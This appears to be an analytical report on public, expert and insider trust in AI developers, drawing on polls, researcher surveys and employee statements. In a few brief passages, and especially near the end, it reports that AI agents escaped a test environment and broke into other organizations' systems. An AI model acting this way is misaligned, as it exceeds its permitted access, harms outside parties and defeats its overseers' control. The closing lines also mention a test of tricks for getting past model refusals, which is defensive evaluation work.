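Few international surveys directly measure trust in AI developers. Morning Consult comes closest, measuring trust in ChatGPT, a product rather than a developer, in 28 countries. In April 2026, trust exceeded distrust by 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil. The margin was 22 points in Germany, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada.

Laughlin's figures show a larger divide in trust between most rich countries and most poorer ones than between English-speaking countries and other rich ones. He concludes that distrust of AI is almost entirely concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, but the Netherlands and Sweden had about the same level of trust as Britain, and less than the United States. The trend does support his conclusion. Among the 15 countries whose changes he lists, trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and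 Australia over the year to April 2026.

Some of that divide may come from sampling, since online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many city dwellers and graduates. Stanford HAI gives this warning about another study, in which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. The researchers report that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. They found that 53% of employees worldwide trusted AI for work, compared with 40% to 48% in most North American and European countries. The questions were about relying on AI's output and sharing information with it, so they measured trust in the tools rather than in their developers.

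Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across those countries, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The question covers banks and shops as well as AI developers, and privacy is only one part of safety, so the figure is weak evidence of how far people trust a developer's tests.

The same survey has much clearer data on trust in governments. On average, 54% of people across the countries surveyed trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 65% in India, but 49% in Germany and 39% in Britain. The United States came last at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary. Trust in American regulation is low abroad too. In Pew's 25-country survey, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

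Britons, like Americans, support regulation but distrust the regulator. In polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, TechRound reported. But 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when it wrote the rules. If these were agree/disagree questions, both figures are probably somewhat too high, though wording alone is unlikely to explain majorities this large.

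British opinion of the companies is also poor. In the YouGov poll, 59% had an unfavorable view of AI companies, compared with 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for big technology companies. Social media companies did worse, at 64%, and YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. As in the United States, though, people think better of the product than of the industry that makes it, and more Britons trust ChatGPT than distrust it.

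Americans trust developers about as much as people in other rich countries do, judging by the evidence on ChatGPT. Their low trust in their own government to regulate AI is more unusual. Pew's finding that people doubt the government even more than the companies may therefore not hold in countries such as Singapore, where most people trust the government on AI.

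## Whether the public expects the risks to be handled

People who distrust AI developers might still expect the risks to be handled, because they trust the government or think the dangers will turn out to be small. Most Americans don't seem to expect this. They worry that AI companies have done too little to prevent harm, doubt that government policy will make up for it, and think AI is developing too fast. But they also use AI more and more, about half think it is good for them personally, and they rank it well below the economy when deciding how to vote. The public therefore seems somewhat complacent in its priorities, even though most people don't expect the risks to be handled.

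### Whether Americans expect someone to act

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some respondents may have been reacting to OpenAI's disclosure over the summer that its agents broke into another company's systems, or to an Anthropic researcher's resignation earlier in September over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Someone who worries about the companies may still expect the government to step in.

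CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in May, before the summer's disclosures. Two-thirds said that US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Majorities across age groups and education levels took this view, while Republicans were divided. "Appropriate" is vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of cheating at school rather than dangerous models. Still, people who assumed the government had AI under control would not answer this way.

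A larger poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos gave a similar result. It surveyed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel on October 9–13. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, while only 22% thought it was doing about the right amount. Even among Republicans, whose party held the White House, 54% said too little.

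Few Americans seem to think the risks are small enough to ignore. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions.

Most also say AI is moving too fast, and the share changes little when pollsters offer "not sure" as an answer. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included "not sure". In that survey, 63% said too quickly, 19% the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The polls were eight months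 apart, so the comparison isn't exact. But if people without an opinion were inflating the AP-NORC figure for "too fast", Pew's should have been noticeably lower.

A sizable minority of Americans, and possibly a small majority, may have some hope that companies or government will handle the risks, but very few are confident of it. Pew's February figures imply that between 33% and 58% have at least some confidence in one or the other. The share is 33% if the two groups overlap as much as possible and 58% if they don't overlap at all. The same calculation for high confidence gives a range of 8% to 13%.

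### Signs of complacency

The best evidence for complacency comes from the Anthropic Public Record, the survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025. Anthropic listed 20 possible harms from AI, and for 17 of them most respondents were "not worried". The exceptions were job loss (64% worried), people becoming unable to think without AI (56%), and misinformation (52%). Respondents were more likely to worry about people misusing AI for things like crime, surveillance or terrorism than about AI "going rogue".

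Anthropic asked respondents to flag the harms that concerned them personally, then rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. It counted anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher as worried. This low threshold makes the worried share larger. But people given 20 items may flag only a few, and respondents who skipped a harm or answered "don't know" stayed in the total without counting as worried. The word "personally" may also have led people to pass over dangers they consider serious for the country but not for themselves. The published figures don't show whether these effects together raised or lowered the worried share.

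Even if the result is accurate, it is weak evidence of complacency. Someone who worries a great deal about losing her job and about fake news is worried about AI, even if 18 other harms don't worry her at all. Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents. The survey also predates the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026.

AI use is also rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it personally fell from 51% to 38%. This would suggest growing confidence if people used only technology they thought was safe.

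Americans' worry about AI rose along with their use of it. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* compares Quinnipiac University's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found that, compared with 2024, more people called themselves knowledgeable about AI and more said it does more harm than good.

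Heavy AI users worry less. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic thinks the difference probably reflects the outlook of people who adopt new technology early. If so, later adopters may stay as worried as they are now, even after they start using AI.

### How wording changes the picture

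In the October ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The rest do not necessarily expect the danger to be averted. The phrase "high risk" combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call the risk high because everyone would die, or might not call it high because extinction probably won't happen.

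Other survey questions about losing control of AI produce larger numbers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted on September 16–18, 2026. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Harming people is a much less extreme outcome than killing everyone, and people can worry about things they consider unlikely.

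YouGov also conducted Anthropic's survey, but fewer than half of respondents there were worried about AI going rogue. One likely reason for the difference is that CBS asked about the danger more directly, while Anthropic's respondents had to pick it out of a list of 20 options. Another is that ten months passed between the surveys, and in that time AI models broke into other organizations' systems. There is no way to tell how much each contributed without an experiment that varied only the wording.

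The largest figure comes from the AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can hold this view without believing that AI is likely to escape control.

A question about whether AI "could" get out of control will generally draw more agreement than one about a high risk, because people can think something is possible without thinking it likely. Asking whether people are "concerned" also tends to produce a large number, because it includes those who are only mildly uneasy. Depending on which question they cite, an advocate could therefore report that a third of Americans fear the worst from AI, that most do, or that four in five want protection from it.

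Wording has a similar effect on judgments of AI as a whole. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% said it does more good. Many of the people who told ABC that AI is bad for society may see real benefits as well. But even with the middle option, far more people in Gallup's poll thought AI does more harm than thought it does more good.

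### How much AI matters to voters

The worry people report in polls may have little influence on how they vote. Polls about the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, are a better measure of how much AI matters to voters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first, at 84%.

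AI's 44% is close to the shares for abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%), and slightly above the share for the environment and climate (41%). Issues with such scores can still decide some people's votes. But voters could give that answer for as many issues as they liked, and the shares add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. The 44% is therefore a much weaker sign of AI's importance to voters than it sounds. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important (54% to 34%).

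Questions that make voters choose among issues show their priorities more clearly. In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) reported, voters picking their most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's pre-election polling.

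AI did affect the election through data centers, the buildings full of computers that run the models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. About nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living major factors. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that state and local voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio.

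These votes are poor evidence about trust in safety claims, because most opponents had other reasons. For the article's August survey, 1,000 adults explained their opposition in their own words. They mentioned environmental damage most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), a general distrust of AI and its industry (13%), and higher utility bills (10%). Residents might vote against a data center because of its water use without having any opinion about whether OpenAI tests its models properly.

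The researchers also found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party and ideology. This doesn't show that data centers changed anyone's vote, since people may adopt the position of a candidate they already like.

In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted that AI would be "background music", adding to people's anxiety about the economy without dominating the campaign. That was about right for AI in general, though data centers mattered more than the phrase suggests.

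A voter who ranks AI below food prices isn't necessarily complacent about it, since she may expect AI to do serious damage in ten years but need to buy groceries this week. Legislators may still feel little more pressure to act than if she were complacent, because few voters will punish them for neglecting the issue.

### Why worried people might do little

People who say they are worried about AI but do little about it could have at least four reasons. They may be confident that someone will act, have paid little attention, expect to escape the harm themselves, or think nothing they do would help. Each reason should produce different survey answers.

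| Reason for doing little | Expects serious harm? | Expects someone to prevent it? | What else a survey should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that someone will act | Only if nobody acts | Yes | High trust in government or companies |
| Low attention | No firm view | No firm view | Many "not sure" answers and little knowledge of AI news |
| Personal optimism | Yes, but mainly for others | Either | Better expectations for oneself than for other people |
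| Resignation | Yes | No | A sense of having no influence |

**Confidence that someone will act** fits the American data worst. Two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, and about as many say the government does too little. Many also don't seem to expect a change of party to help. In the October ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans.

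Psychological research gives a reason to expect more confidence than this. *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (Shepherd and Kay, 2012) proposes that people who feel unable to understand an issue depend on the government to deal with it, that this makes them want to trust the government, and that they then avoid information that might disturb that trust. The paper's five studies, with 511 adults in the United States and Canada, tested this on the economy, energy and the environment, but not on AI.

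In one study, researchers gave 58 Canadians either a simple or a complicated description of the economy. Those who read the complicated version felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy, and were less interested in learning about it. In another study, people who felt they knew little about oil supplies became more reluctant to learn about them when a shortage seemed close.

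Some people may well leave AI to the authorities because it is at least as hard to understand as the economy. But the study had only 58 participants, and it compared two groups without showing that trust was high in either. Confusion could make Americans trust the government slightly more and still leave most of them distrustful. To test the idea on AI, a researcher could give some people a simple account of a model's safety tests and others a complicated one, then ask both groups how much they trust the government to deal with the risks.

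Confidence may be a better explanation in countries such as Singapore, where most people trust their government to regulate AI.

**Low attention** explains somewhat more. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 70% told Gallup that they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but these figures suggest that most have at least heard about the debate. They know much less about individual companies, and most have no opinion of Anthropic. Probably few could describe a safety framework. Most people therefore know enough to worry about AI, but not enough to judge a particular safety claim or ask a member of Congress for a particular law.

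In several polls, people are more optimistic about AI's effects on themselves than on society. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally. The gap appeared in both parties. Republicans were more likely to call AI good for themselves (57%) than for society (51%), and Democrats were less likely to call it bad for themselves (55%) than for society (63%).

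The gap is wider for jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 69% of employed people were not especially worried about losing their own jobs to it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern a year earlier. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 2026, 56% of registered voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States, while 30% said it hurts their own lives and 43% said it makes no difference to them.

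In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein found a similar tendency. He asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, such as being fired from a job. A group can't be better off than its own average, so at least some of them were too optimistic.

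Weinstein suspected that people think of what protects them and forget that others have protections too. He had students list what affected their own chances of eight events, then showed the lists to a second group. Reading the lists made the second group less optimistic, but still unrealistically so. In a later study, he asked 296 people in New Jersey about 32 hazards and found this optimism strongest for problems people thought they could prevent and problems they assumed would already have appeared if they were going to. A worker who has used AI for two years and kept her job might likewise assume that if she were going to lose it to AI, she would have lost it already.

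The AI polls don't show that this optimism is *unrealistic*. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine in ten workers correctly expected to keep their own. To test for Weinstein's bias, a pollster would have to ask workers whether they thought they were more or less likely to lose their jobs than other people in the same occupation.

The optimism is also limited, and some of it may be fading. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gottfried and colleagues also found that more Americans expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete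 rose seven points in a year, to 27%. That question covers all technology, but AI is the most likely reason for the rise.

Personal optimism can't easily explain inaction on the gravest risks, because no one is less likely than other people to die in an event that kills everyone. It could more easily explain inaction on a risk like job loss, since a nurse may reasonably think that she is less likely than a translator to lose her job.

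**Resignation** fits the combination of strong worry and little faith in the authorities better than the other explanations, but there is little direct evidence for it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the highway day and night. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His remark is an example of resignation, but one remark can't establish how common the attitude is.

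Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This suggests that they aren't satisfied with the control they have, but some may think they can get more. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable". People who believe this may still think they can influence how safe AI is, just as people who accept that cars are here to stay campaign for speed limits.

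The data center votes suggest that any resignation is incomplete. Most of the opposition was about water, noise and other local problems, but voters given a direct chance to limit part of the AI industry almost always took it. No ballot let them vote on whether a developer had tested its model well enough.

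## Whether developers are more optimistic than the public

AI experts in the United States are far more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for medicine, work and the economy. But most Americans doubt that anyone will handle the risks of AI, and the experts are nearly as doubtful about companies and government. Many AI researchers also see a real chance of catastrophe. No representative survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other developer seems to exist, so their views must be inferred from surveys of wider groups and from the employees who speak publicly.

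### Experts and the public on the same questions

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew report, provides the fullest comparison. Between August and October 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, keeping those who lived in the United States and worked on AI. Pew couldn't weight the expert sample because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the profession, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

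| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
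| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The gaps on personal benefit and on how people do their jobs are the widest in the table, and Stanford HAI lists other large gaps in Pew's results. For example, 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. Experts were about as pessimistic as the public about elections, with 11% expecting a positive impact, compared with 9% of the public. They were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

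Men were more optimistic than women in both groups, so a mostly male sample of experts could explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because 36% of women experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men in the general public.

The gap between experts and the public nearly disappears when the question is about companies or regulation. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that neither group has much confidence in the companies or the government. An expert can expect AI to transform medicine and still doubt that companies will develop it responsibly.

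Some of the experts' optimism about benefits may come from expecting AI to improve faster than the public does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The public's median was 2037. But faster progress could also bring dangers sooner, so these timelines are a poor measure of how safe experts expect AI to be.

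### Company experts and academics

Experts' confidence in companies depended heavily on where they worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies and 59% of the public. Since the academics are experts too, knowing a lot about AI evidently doesn't make people trust the companies that sell it.

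Academics and company experts differed less in their confidence in government than in their confidence in companies. Pew Research Center found that 56% of the academics and 48% of the company experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The company experts were more doubtful of the government than of companies, while the academics were slightly more doubtful of companies.

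These figures come closest to showing what developers' staff think, but "private company or business" covers any firm that employs an AI expert, including banks and hospitals. The survey also took place almost two years before developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The company researchers were less skeptical than the academics that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The sample is too small to show how common these views are among developers' staff.

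### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest regular survey on catastrophic risk and has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023 and analyzed answers from 1,580 of them.

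The survey asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18%, because a minority gave very high estimates. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

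The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16% to 18%. The median exaggerates the change because people tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so it can jump when a few respondents switch from one to the other.

Researchers can give such answers and still be optimistic overall. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This resembles the view of the optimists who expect a good result but want a lot of work on safety. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more or much more research on AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine learning researchers thought safety should have a higher priority.

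Researchers disagreed much more about speed. AI Impacts asked them what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. The questions differ, and the researchers answered more than a year earlier, but the gap is large enough to suggest that researchers were more comfortable with the pace than the public is.

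That may have changed since. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping. Still, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29% expected it to be bad. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

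The AI Impacts survey has its own weakness, since only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied. If 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of the rest would have, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%. Nobody knows whether the researchers who didn't reply are more or less worried than those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust it is.

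More importantly for this question, the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents developers' staff, because the most advanced AI companies publish less and less in the venues from which it drew its list of researchers.

Other surveys make extinction look like a minor concern. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The article presents this as a correction to media hype.

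Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers consider catastrophe a serious possibility but not the most pressing problem.

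It is hard to say whether the public is more or less optimistic about catastrophe than researchers are. The October ABC poll measured how many Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction, not what probability they gave it. To compare the groups, a pollster would have to ask a random sample of the public for a probability, using AI Impacts' wording.

### Employees who have spoken out

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing recklessly. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he also said that AI developers' employees sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with the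 warning and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

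The same article describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

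This is strong evidence that some people inside the companies, including senior people, are seriously worried. But we can infer little from it about how common the worry is, because these people chose to speak.

The signatures on a letter count only people who agree with it. If the companies whose staff signed had 10,000 employees between them, 1,100 signatures would be 11% of the workforce. Some of the other 89% would disagree with the letter, but others might share its concerns and not sign because they disliked the wording, feared their managers, or never saw it. Resignations are even harder to generalize from, because an engineer who leaves over safety may write a post that millions read, while one who leaves for better pay usually doesn't explain the move publicly.

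Palisade acknowledges that it approached interviewees through its contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. This kind of self-selection can affect results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median chance of catastrophe of about 50% before it began, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The two surveys differed a little in their question and answer options, but most of the gap probably comes from who decided to attend.

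Public statements may also understate how worried developers are. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. His account is secondhand, and he was explaining his own resignation. Any large developer could test his claim by commissioning an anonymous survey of all its employees.

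Amodei's essay needs to be read more cautiously, because a chief executive speaks for his company's interests as well as for himself. A slower industry would reduce the pressure on Anthropic, and a reputation for caution may help it with customers and regulators. The essay could still be sincere. Irving complained that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own.

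### Why insiders might be more optimistic

Experts' optimism about benefits, and company experts' greater confidence in companies, could come from evidence, their choice of job or their pay. The public should give insiders' optimism more weight if it comes from evidence.

Better information explains some of the experts' optimism about AI's benefits. In 2024, 98% of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of adults. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. People who know how to get good results from AI may reasonably expect more from it. But Americans have since used AI more without becoming less worried, so experience alone probably won't close the gap.

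Better information is a less convincing explanation for trust in companies, since academics are as doubtful as the public. Company experts could reply that, unlike the academics, they have seen how their employers make decisions. But not all of them found it reassuring, and one told Pew that companies give responsibility too little weight when deciding what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

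Self-selection can produce optimism among developers' staff even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 computer science graduates are evenly divided between optimists and pessimists about AI. If 20% of the optimists and 5% of the pessimists go to work for developers, the companies will hire 100 optimists and 25 pessimists, so 80% of the new staff will be optimists. Resignations can add to the effect, because if worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will be more optimistic on average.

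Selection can also bring worried people to AI developers. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both worry about the risks, but they disagree about where they can do more good. A developer may therefore employ unusually optimistic product engineers and unusually worried safety researchers, and an average of their views would describe neither group well.

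If **financial interest** explains developers' optimism, employees should be especially confident about the companies that pay them. Pew's results fit this, since academics and company experts differed by 21 points in their confidence in companies but by only 8 in their confidence in government. Employees who own shares stand to gain a great deal if investors and customers think AI is safe. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a developer pays her.

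But self-selection would produce the same pattern, because people who distrust companies are less likely to work for one. Financial interest also doesn't easily explain why Hubinger and Nanda give such high estimates of the danger. Cynics suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the product is. That might benefit a company in some cases, but it seems unlikely to reassure customers. Coxon, who had just given up his job, denied that it was marketing.

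Engineers who have seen problems solved might expect the next one to be solved too. Someone who has watched chatbots progress from clumsy paragraphs to working software may assume that today's faults are temporary. No survey seems to have tested this, and Pew's results offer mixed support. Experts were much less worried than the public about job losses, but slightly more worried about inaccurate information. If seeing faults fixed made experts complacent, they should have been less worried than the public about inaccuracy, since engineers have worked on it for years.

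The available surveys can't separate these causes. A better study would question graduates before they chose their jobs and again two years later. If those who later joined AI developers were already more optimistic, that would point to self-selection. If they became more optimistic only after joining, the cause would more likely be information, money or habit. It would also help to ask employees about rival companies as well as their own, because an employee who owns shares in OpenAI has little financial reason to think well of Anthropic.

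### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a theory of who doubts a technology in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems knew how uncertain the accuracy figures were. People who were committed to the missiles but hadn't produced the figures, such as officials and officers who relied on them, tended to take them at face value. The strongest doubts came from opponents of the missile program and people committed to a rival technology, such as bombers. Doubt was therefore fairly high among those closest to the technical work, lowest at a middle distance, and highest among those furthest away. MacKenzie graphed this pattern and called the low point the certainty trough. The graph is a sketch based on his historical research, and he did not fit it to survey data.

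Applied to AI, the theory predicts that researchers who run a model's safety tests will have more doubts about the results than the managers who announce them or the businesses that buy the model, and that critics of the industry will have the most. If so, asking whether "developers" are optimistic lumps the more doubtful researchers together with the more confident managers.

The right-hand side of MacKenzie's curve fits the polls fairly well. In the British YouGov poll, people who used AI every day thought much better of AI companies than people who never used it. Daily users resemble his committed users, although someone who never uses AI isn't necessarily an opponent of it.

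Evidence for the left-hand side of MacKenzie's trough, where the makers of a technology are less certain about it than its users, is weaker. Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Pew's experts worried about inaccurate information at least as much as the public did. Both results suggest that technical knowledge doesn't remove doubt. But Pew's company experts had more confidence in companies than its academic experts did, which contradicts the theory if the company experts make the technology. If many of them work for firms that merely use AI, they belong in the trough, and the result fits the theory. Pew's categories are too broad to separate these groups. Its question was also about companies' conduct, whereas MacKenzie was writing about confidence in technical results.

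Research on climate modeling suggests that people who build something don't always know its weaknesses best. *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, found that some climate modelers were too invested in their models to judge them critically, while scientists who worked with observations could be more alert to the models' faults. An AI researcher who has spent two years on a safety method may have the same difficulty. Researchers could check this by showing a developer's safety claim to the people who ran the tests, their managers, business customers and outside evaluators, and asking each group how likely the claim was to hold up in use.

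## Whether developers' safety claims have held up

AI developers' record is better evidence of whether they deserve public trust than polls, which measure only how much people trust them. Up to December 2026, developers' safety claims held up best where anyone could check them, such as whether a company had published its test results, and worst where they described what happened inside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI learned from another company that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the other company's systems.

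### How an outsider can check a claim

Test results are easiest to check once a model is on sale, because outsiders can run their own tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that tries common tricks for getting past a model's refusals. A poor score would be stronger evidence against a developer's claim that its model resists such tricks than a good score would be for it, because attackers may know tricks that the test leaves out. Outsiders can't check results this way when the tests use private data, as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol.

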